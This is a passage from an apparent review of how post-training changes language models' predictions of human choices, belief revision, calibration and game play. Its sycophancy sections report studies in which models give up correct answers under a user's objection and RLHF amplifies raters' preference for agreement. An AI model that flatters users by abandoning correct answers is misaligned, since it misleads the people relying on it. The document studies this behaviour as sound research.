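Shapira and colleagues link their findings to diversity collapse, since preference training raises the probabilities of highly rewarded answers and lowers the rest. Their measure is poorly suited to detecting such a collapse. Suppose that people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate 80% of the time after the opponent cooperates and 30% of the time after the opponent defects, and that the two situations are equally common. The next table compares four hypothetical predictors.

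| Predictor | After cooperation | After betrayal | Correlation with decisions | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 25 points |
| Too optimistic throughout | 95% | 45% | 0.50 | 15 points |
| Expects forgiveness | 80% | 85% | −0.50 | 27.5 points |

With two situations, correlation penalises only the predictor that gets their order wrong. It does not penalise the overconfident predictor, even though that predictor has lost all its variety, or the one that is too optimistic by the same amount in both situations. With more than two situations, overconfidence can lower the correlation, because it pushes predictions of 70% and 95% to almost the same value. But it preserves their order, so it would not normally turn a clearly positive correlation into a clearly negative one.

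In bargaining, some of the correlations between the models' predictions and people's decisions changed sign after post-training. The correlation fell from 0.39 to −0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.34 to −0.10 for Olmo 3 7B. After post-training, these models tended to give acceptance a higher probability in cases where people were less likely to accept. A better explanation than lost diversity alone is that post-training changed how the predictions depend on the situation, which could happen if the reward for accepting differs from one offer to the next.

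For models whose correlation only fell towards zero, either explanation could be right. Researchers could test which by rescaling each post-trained model's log-odds to fit half of the human decisions, then scoring the rescaled model on the other half. If rescaling closed most of the gap, overconfidence would be the main cause.

### Larger collections of human choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. It scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, which penalises overconfidence as well as wrong predictions. If a person rejects an offer, the penalty is 0.9 for a model that gave acceptance a 60% probability and 4.6 for one that gave it 99%.

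Base models were better at predicting human players in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both small by the usual conventions. The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models continued to improve.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether overconfidence could account for the gap. Overconfidence sharpens a model's distribution but leaves its most likely option unchanged, so it should not affect how often that option matches the person's choice. Post-trained models matched people's choices less often, so overconfidence cannot be the only cause, which agrees with the sign changes in bargaining.

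The two studies seem to disagree about choices between gambles. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, including this one, while Shapira and colleagues found that it improved them for lotteries. The prompts may explain the difference. The psychology transcripts contained a participant's entire session, so the model could see that person's earlier choices, while each lottery prompt stood alone. Both results would make sense if base models are better than post-trained ones at using a record of earlier behaviour.

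*SimBench* asked models to predict how a group's answers would split across the options, using 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than treating all options as equally likely. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. For a question with two options, the change from gain to loss would come at a split of about 76–24.

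Hu and colleagues estimated that post-training raised the score by 4.72 points overall. They divided this into a gain of 6.46 points from better instruction-following and other benefits, and a loss of 1.74 points from less spread-out predictions. The division is uncertain because they read token probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models for percentages, and some of the 6.46 points may come from this difference in method.

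Their results for OLMo 2 isolate the preference stage, because the models before and after DPO both gave percentages.

| OLMo 2 size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the other two models' scores by 30 and 8.5 points. Much of the gain at 13B was a recovery from an unusually bad SFT result. Preference-based fine-tuning therefore does not always make a model worse at estimating what people will choose. No comparable checkpoint test exists for games with many rounds, where the base models' advantage is largest.

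### Simulated judges and survey respondents

Some researchers avoid relying on a model's default expectations by telling it which rule a person follows. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned old London criminal trials into games in which a prosecutor reveals evidence and a court decides whether to convict. Without special instructions, large post-trained models playing the court updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. People often do not, so such a model would simulate a stubborn judge poorly.

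The researchers then put equations for biased updating into the prompts. One raises the weight of the evidence to a power β. With β = 0.5, a person who puts the chance of a "rock-lover" at 20% and then sees one rock would move only to 26%, instead of the correct 33%. Large models could follow rules like this from a prompt, while small ones needed reinforcement learning. The study shows that post-trained models can imitate a specified bias, but the researchers did not compare the models' decisions with those of human players, and someone still has to find out which rule real people use.

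Describing the person in ordinary words may help less. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and clinical diagnosis to their prompts, predictions of individual responses hardly changed for either type of model.

In surveys, a model's accuracy depends on what researchers ask it to do. GPT-4o was more accurate when it estimated poll results than when it answered as one respondent at a time, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that base and post-trained models have different strengths in these two tasks. Further training can also improve predictions if the model is trained to match human behaviour. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on poll results and brought them closer to the public's answers, even for groups and surveys that were not in the training data. Binz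 and colleagues found a similar gain on new tasks for Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments. Whether post-training harms prediction therefore depends on what it rewards.

A prompt that helps a language model predict individuals' survey answers can make its simulation match the whole population less closely. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this in a sample of 340 people and two questions. The models almost never predicted a neutral answer. A model can also match the totals for every question without producing realistic people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), no model covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. Under the main settings, all did worse than a simple program that drew each answer independently from the totals for that question.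 A simulation of a repeated game could likewise have the right share of cooperators in every round but no player who retaliates after a betrayal.

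## How post-training changes belief revision

Base models predict people best in games with a long record of earlier moves, so post-training may change how a model uses what it has already seen. Most research on how models revise their answers instead tests how they respond to a person's claim that an answer is right or wrong. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. They usually count how many answers change, but that count can mislead because it depends on how sure the model was at the start as well as on how much weight it gives the claim.

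### Firmness and push

Firmness is the log-odds by which a model favours its own answer over a named alternative before it sees new information:

firmness = log(P(own answer) / P(alternative))

Firmness is the log-odds of the model's current answer, and push is the amount by which new information reduces them. For example, a remark might have a push of 1.0 against the model's current answer to a two-option question. If the model gives that answer a probability of 60%, its firmness is log(60/40), or 0.41. The remark lowers this to −0.59, a probability of about 36%, so the answer changes. A model at 95% has a firmness of 2.94, which the same remark lowers to 1.94, or about 87%, so the answer stays. The push is the same in both cases, but counting changed answers would make the second model look more resistant.

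Under Bayes' rule, the correct push is the natural logarithm of the probability of the evidence if the alternative is right divided by its probability if the current answer is right. A push of 1.0 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. The correct push doesn't depend on the starting belief, so an ideal reasoner has the same push for firm and loose beliefs but changes its firm answers less often. Unjustified firmness is still a problem because it protects mistakes from correction as well as right answers from bad advice.

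### Claims placed before a question

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Four were the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo-2 7B. Three were the SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. The other six were the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

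The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA and a set from earlier research on sycophancy. The researchers gave each model a question alone, and then with an added first sentence that named one option, such as "I think the answer is B". They wrote 40 kinds of sentence, which varied who made the claim, how reliable that speaker was and how strongly the claim was put. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The results below cover cases where a model answered correctly on its own and the added sentence named a wrong option.

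Such claims already swayed base models, and some speakers swayed them more than others. For example, a professor moved them more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten such orderings between each base model and its post-trained version on all four question sets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly changed how much the speakers differed in influence. In the base models, a professor's statement had a push about 1 greater than a sentence that merely mentioned the option. In the post-trained OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the professor and the user both had a push 2 to 4 greater than the mention. Neither Tülu 3 nor Meta's version of Llama 3.1 showed much of this increase.

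Much of this push has nothing to do with credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet its push was between half and all of the professor's. Seeing a letter makes the model more likely to produce that letter. The unreliable stranger's claim should count against the option it names. If someone picks the right one of four options only 5% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, they name B with probability 0.05 when B is right and 0.95/3, or about 0.32, when C is right. Hearing them say "B" should therefore produce a push of about −1.8. In all 13 checkpoints, the stranger's claim instead made the named option more likely. Post-training introduced a discount for this speaker, which was small at this model size but reached about 4 in post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more.

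Post-training affected firmness most, multiplying the lead of the model's first choice over its second by between two and twenty, depending on the lineage and the question set. Accuracy did not rise in proportion. In OLMo-2, the lead grew at every stage, while accuracy on MMLU was 56% for the base model, 56% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% at the end. Model size mattered much less than post-training. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 was less firm than the post-trained 8-billion-parameter version (3.5 against 5.0).

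Within each checkpoint, the effect of the statement "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three between the least and most firmly held answers, while firmness increased several-fold. This is roughly the pattern that Bayes' rule requires, and it means that the post-trained models changed fewer answers than their base models mainly because they held their initial answers more firmly.

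This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Yao and colleagues' review, one group found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF made no difference, while a 2023 replication found almost no such agreement in OpenAI's base models. Other studies traced the agreement to instruction tuning or to the preference stage. These studies mostly reported how often models changed their answers, which combines how strongly the models were pushed with how firmly they held their original answers. Some also tested a claim in the prompt, while others tested an objection during a conversation.

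### Objections in conversation

When the user instead objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models largely kept their correct answers. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's answers into five groups by firmness. Except in the two least firm groups for Qwen2.5, base models gave up at most 20% of the correct answers in each group, and they gave up almost none in the firmest. The finished models gave up more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. These comparisons cover three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

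Models changed their answers even more often when the reply named an alternative. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions whose answers they had known. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. For several models, firm answers were no longer harder to change. Every OLMo-2 checkpoint after SFT switched on all of its firmest answers, and the finished Llama 3.1 and Mistral models switched on nearly all of theirs. Tülu 3 switched on between a third and three quarters of its firmest answers, depending on the stage.

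Yao and colleagues call this compliance because normal belief revision would depend on how sure the model was. Their conclusion that post-trained models give in at a rate unrelated to firmness is too broad, because after the bare objection every post-trained model kept firm answers more often than less firm ones. Post-training is also not the only source of the pattern, since the Llama 3.1 base model switched to the named option about half the time at every level of firmness. The finished Qwen2.5 model switched away from only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did, so a post-training recipe can avoid the problem.

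The two lineages with separate checkpoints allow a partial division between SFT and DPO:

| Stage | Firmness, Tülu 3 | Giving in to a bare objection, Tülu 3 | Firmness, OLMo-2 | Giving in to a bare objection, OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rises | Rises to its highest level | Rises | No base model to compare |
| DPO | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Final stage | Unchanged | Stays below the SFT level | Rises | Rises |

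SFT and DPO therefore both make models firmer. Models already give in by the end of SFT, and DPO can make this more or less common. Giving in increased after DPO in OLMo-2, as Blank and colleagues also found in Olmo 3, where the increase persisted through RLVR. Tülu 3 may differ because of the preference pairs chosen for it. In Olmo 3, pairs judged by a GPT model led to less giving in than pairs made from one large and one small model.

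The study also tested every base model in its descendant's chat format, and the format neither created nor removed the effects. The study's main limitation is that it reads a single-letter answer from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that do not reason first. A model that could work through the question again might defend its answer better or find reasons to agree.

### When RLHF amplifies a rater's bias

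The preference stage can in principle create sycophancy from a small bias in the ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia start from the optimum that RLHF aims for, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Sorting the possible answers into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over corrections)

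If 52.5% of raters prefer any answer that agrees with a false belief to any answer that corrects it, the reward gap is 0.1. At β = 0.1, training on this gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, which permanently raises the log-odds by 1.0. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time would then agree 2.7% of the time.

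Light optimisation increases sycophancy if raters' log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction are positive on average. The log-odds are calculated from the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then averaged over all pairs, weighted by how likely the starting model is to produce them. A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive average. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so light optimisation makes the model agree less. Under heavy optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards dominate the averages and can reverse the direction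 of the change.

To see how often the condition holds, the researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user is mistaken, had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common as N grew, and on the others it made sycophancy rarer. This supports the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is a less reliable estimate of what happens in training, because the model was told to agree or to correct, while the theory concerns the answers it would give without those instructions.

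Human ratings suggest that the pressure to agree is small on average and concentrated in particular contexts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable, with ties in 40% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena showed a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but in HH-RLHF that preference was only 3.4 percentage points. The stakes had no consistent effect. Between low-stakes and high-stakes comparisons, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

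These findings are compatible with the theory, which requires a bias only on prompts where the user is wrong. A model may also generalise badly from accurate ratings. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

Ratings by other models can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a model as judge. They chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote scoring rules that emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, the rules that emphasised these values had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 points more often. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, about 7 points across 14 models.

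### Sycophancy as faulty updating

A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, and a model that ignored every objection couldn't help a user who had found a real mistake. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy occurs when a generally useful ability fails and the model gives a claim more weight than its support deserves. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on difficult multiple-choice questions accompanied by a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer.

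The models followed the same claim far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its reply made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the models recognised the claim was wrong but agreed to please the user. However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

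If sycophancy and useful updating are this closely related, reducing one may reduce the other. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good advice.

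The researchers acknowledge that the differences between models could simply reflect how firmly each one holds to its answers. They therefore also instructed each model not to be sycophantic and, in the open models, altered internal activations. Treatments that reduced deference to the user tended to reduce deference to reliable sources as well, with a correlation between the two reductions of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections. However, the behavioural tests counted how often a model adopted a suggested answer, not how strongly the suggestion influenced it, so a treatment that only made the model firmer would produce much the same correlation.

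A more direct test of updating compares a model's stated probabilities with one another. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six post-trained models for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last probability from the others. The researchers then told the models that either the user or a named third person believed the outcome was true. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end, judging moral choices and judging behaviour by a country's customs.

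Even when no opinion was given, the stated probabilities were far from consistent, with typical errors between 0.20 and 0.45. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party raised the log-odds of the outcome by 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would move a probability of 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. For GPT-4o mini, 0.32 of the total effect of 0.40 was present when the opinion was a third party's, so without that control, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the opinion being the user's.

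Atwell and colleagues found that a user's opinion moved all six models closer to the Bayesian answer in some cases and further from it in others. Suppose a model puts a proposition at 50%, and the evidence is twice as likely if the proposition is true, so the model should move to 67%. If it moves to 75% and the user's support takes it to 85%, its error grows from 8 points to 18. If it moves only to 55% and the user's support takes it to 65%, its error shrinks from 12 points to 2. Both patterns follow largely from the arithmetic, because the researchers selected cases where the user's opinion moved the model towards the outcome. Their benchmark also treats the opinion as providing no evidence, so a model that reasonably learned something from it would score worse. They also trained models to update by Bayes' rule, but did not compare base and post-trained models.

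### Calibration from stage to stage

Whether firmness is justified depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group.

Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that post-training can damage this calibration even while accuracy improves (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found the same loss in newer models. It compared base and post-trained versions of three models on three question sets, and the calibration error of the token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons.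 On MMLU, the error rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, from 1.2 to 22.3 for Mistral 7B and from 0.5 to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a number, the error fell in six of the nine comparisons. It usually remained larger than the error of the token probabilities, but the models could clearly still report something about their uncertainty even though their token probabilities had become sharper.

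Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined each stage separately in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The fourth column of the table gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, and the last column gives the entropy of the first token's probabilities.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
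|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.6 |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.8 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.2 |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.9 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common. Part of that increase is because the model became confident more often overall, as confident correct answers also became almost four times as common. The fourth column is a better guide to reliability, and its values worsened by about the same amount at SFT and at DPO. SFT accounts for 48% of the fall in entropy, DPO for 40% and RLVR for 13%, which is close to how OLMo-2's sampling errors are divided between the same stages.

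The exact figures should be treated with caution because the paper gives 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model in different places, and its tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 95% also has a total probability of 86%, so a calibrated model could be wrong more than 5% of the time. The chat format contributed to the overconfidence too. When post-trained models received the same plain prompts as their base models, they made fewer confident errors, but still 4 to 14 times as many as the base models.

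SFT looks less harmful in experiments that hold the data constant. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same questions by different methods, and found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO pairs always matched a correct answer with a wrong answer or an empty reply. Without disagreement in the data, nothing in the DPO objective limits how far the odds of the correct answer should rise. The result therefore concerns the objective, and real preference data, where raters disagree, might harm calibration less. SFT on correct labels also differs from the SFT in Tülu 3, where the model imitates fluent answers to all kinds of requests and has less opportunity to learn how often it is right.

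Models can become overconfident without preference-based training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks made models more accurate than SFT did, but much less well calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that confidence rose during such training, which made existing overconfidence worse. Even reasoning can be enough to cause overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models solving mathematics problems were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first.

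### How comparisons distort probabilities

Preference training can also distort the probabilities a model assigns to possible outcomes, apart from any effect on its confidence in a single answer. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. They measured how often each of the 12 possible outcomes occurred by running 80 variations of each push. The model's predictions were accurate at first. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge saw the actual outcome and picked the closer of two candidates.

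Although the judge was truthful, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 variations. A simplified case shows why this happens. If a cube stops on the left half the time, on the right half the time and never in the middle, then in a comparison of "left" with "middle", left wins when the cube stops on the left, but middle wins when it stops on the right, because middle is closer. Each outcome wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this only by giving all three equal scores, so the impossible outcome gets a probability of one third, and more data would not change that. Shi and colleagues calculated the distorted optimum before training, and the trained model ended up near it. When they replaced the Bradley–Terry objective with one that accounted for the judge's rule, training on the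 same comparisons kept the predictions accurate.

In this experiment, preference training made the model's predictions more spread out, raising their entropy from 0.54 to over 1.4, against a true value of 0.53. The outcome the model rated most likely was still usually correct. Someone measuring diversity without a target distribution could have counted the higher entropy as an improvement. With a safety threshold chosen before the training, the model rejected too many safe pushes and lost about 3 points of utility per decision. But when the researchers left out physically impossible outcomes, the average loss was below 1 point.

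Shi and colleagues did not use the reference model that RLHF and DPO normally use, and this could change the direction of the error. Under the odds formula for those methods, an outcome with almost no probability under the reference model remains very unlikely if it wins half its comparisons. Instead, the formula predicts that training will count the same evidence twice. Suppose the cube stops on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and the reference model already gives these probabilities. Truthful comparisons favour left by 7 to 3, so at β = 1 training squares the odds and the model predicts left 84% of the time. At β = 0.1, it predicts left more than 99.9% of the time.

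### When the evidence is an opponent's moves

The arithmetic of firmness also applies to games. In the earlier rock-lover example, each rock doubled the odds that the opponent favoured rock, a push of 0.69. A player who is 60% sure that the opponent is choosing evenly will think a preference for rock more likely after one rock, and a player who is 95% sure will do so after five in a row. A player with a firmness of 10, which some of the post-trained models in Yao and colleagues' study exceeded on ordinary questions, would need fifteen. Such a player could appear not to learn at all in a ten-round game, even if it weighed every move correctly.

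Giving in to objections is less likely to carry over to rock-paper-scissors, because the conversational effect depended on a reply to the model's own answer, and an opponent who plays rock is not disputing anything the model has said. An announcement such as "I will play rock" is closer to the claims that Yao and colleagues tested, and a model might believe it too readily. Merely mentioning an option could also matter. A model might be more likely to produce "rock" after a record full of that word, even when the best reply is paper, but nobody has tested this at each stage of training.

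Models must also remember earlier evidence before they can learn from it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo-2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. These results give no sign that preference training makes recall worse. However, remembering an opponent's moves is easier than inferring a habit from them, and the post-trained models that lost at rock-paper-scissors had every earlier round in their prompts. Researchers have begun to read beliefs about opponents from models' hidden states, but the studies of push described here all used verbal claims. A direct test would show the same sequences of moves to checkpoints from before and after DPO, ask each for the probabilities of the next move, and compare how those probabilities change after every round with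 the changes Bayes' rule prescribes.

Poor calibration would harm play only in some games. In ordinary matching pennies, a player only needs to know which side the opponent is more likely to choose, so exaggerating the probability doesn't matter. In Foster's version with a prize multiplier of 8, Row should choose Top whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. If Column plays Left 20% of the time, Top earns $24 on average and Bottom $18. A model that had sharpened its estimate from 20% to 5% would still correctly predict Column's more common move, but it would choose Bottom and lose an average of $6 per round.

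## What internal states show about beliefs and cooperation

A model can play badly because it misjudges its opponent or because it fails to act on a sound judgement. Researchers can't tell which from the moves alone, so some look for the model's judgement of its opponent in its internal activations. They have used the same methods to study why many models cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tendency that some attribute to RLHF.

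### Probes, the logit lens and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which the next layer modifies.

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies numbers from a model's internal state by weights and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the right answer, such as the opponent's card, and test the formula on new games. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

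The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities, and applies it to the hidden state at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden state while the model runs. If adding the direction for "the opponent has a high card" changes the model's bet, that direction affects the decision. Clamping instead sets the amount of a direction in the hidden state to a fixed value.

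### What models represent and what they report

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In repeated matrix games, the model chose between two moves against an opponent that picked its moves with fixed probabilities. In an enlarged form of Kuhn poker, three players each held one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, everyone gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who doesn't know the word.

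The researchers tried to read five facts from a model's hidden state just before it chose its action, and separately asked the model for each fact. Trained probes were more accurate than the models' statements on four of the facts: the opponent's move probabilities, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The models' statements were more accurate only for the secret word. For that fact, the researchers compared the hidden state with the model's internal representation of each word instead of training a probe.

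This comparison favours the probes, which learned from hundreds or thousands of solved games, while the models had no such practice. For example, the researchers chose each opponent's chance of playing A uniformly between 0% and 100%. A probe could learn this from its training games, but the models' prompt didn't mention it. If the opponent plays A in the first round, the best estimate of that chance is 67%, while a model that used the observed frequency would estimate 100%.

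A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading the model's conclusion. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula directly to the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's move probabilities, which are close to a simple count. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent belonged to, so the model must have done some of the reasoning for those facts.

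Probes identified a model's opponent less accurately when the judgement took several steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by their move probabilities, probes on the larger models picked the right one more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each opponent had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds, and was sometimes close to 50% when the model had to derive each opponent's strategy from its payoffs. Yet in this last condition, Llama chose the best reply to the true opponent 94% of the time, more often than in the easier conditions. Good play therefore didn't always require a belief that a probe could find.

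### Updates that shrink over a long game

When a prompt gives the two types' move probabilities, Bayes' rule determines how much each move should shift the log-odds between them. In one prompt, the first type played A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each A should raise the log-odds of the second type by log(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, and each B should lower them by 0.67.

Sobotka and colleagues compared such values with the changes in the probes' estimates. Llama's changes were about the right size in the early rounds but too small later. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, the same drop took only three turns.

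A model whose push is half the correct size needs about twice as much evidence to reach the same belief, so in play it could look like a model with high firmness. Some of the drift may come from the probes, which could be less precise when a model is already nearly certain, but the models' stated probabilities also drifted. The same happened more slowly with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The probes recovered the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden state more easily than the middle ones. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by changing its behaviour in the middle of a game. That would work only if the moves that are easiest to decode also influence Llama's play the most.

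### Accurate beliefs and poor moves

To measure how much payoff the models lost by not using these beliefs, the researchers calculated which move had the highest expected payoff given the probe's estimate of the opponent. This move earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the matrix games. For Llama, it achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's probabilities. Llama's own play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play.

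The 95% figure counts any gain, however small, so it includes games where the model gave the best move a 90% probability. But the models still fell short when the researchers replaced each model's probabilities with its most likely move.

The models' failure to use their beliefs can't fully explain their poor play. The payoffs were random, so in about half the games one move was better whatever the opponent did, and the player needed no belief about the opponent. Since the models fell short in about 95% of games, they must have fallen short in most of these too. One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. It still preferred A when B was listed first.

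Steering the hidden state towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70% of matrix-game trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, steering worked no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves more than steering did, but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

Newer models may be better at acting on their stated beliefs. In games with two moves, playing the best reply to its own stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of cases. In games with three moves, the figure was 28.1%.

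The opponents in these matrix games never adapted, so a player did best by always choosing the better move. The models lost points because they chose poorly, not because they were predictable. A sharper distribution over moves would have helped them if it had favoured the better move.

### The same tests on base models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of hidden facts in matrix games on Qwen3 8B and 14B before and after post-training, using 800 to 1,600 games per test. In the base models too, the probes were in most cases more accurate than the models' own statements, and accuracy again tended to fall as the number of steps grew. The researchers conclude that post-training is not the main cause of the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' statements.

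This is good evidence that a model with no preference training can represent more than it reports. It is weaker evidence about the other failures, because the comparison did not cover how models update their beliefs over a long game or use them to choose moves. Preference-based fine-tuning might still widen or narrow either gap.

### Scoring every decision in poker-like games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their moves, without looking inside the models. Three post-trained models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Mistral-Nemo) played five small games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against four programmed opponents. At every decision, the researchers asked the model for a move and then, in a separate request, for the probabilities of what the opponent was hiding.

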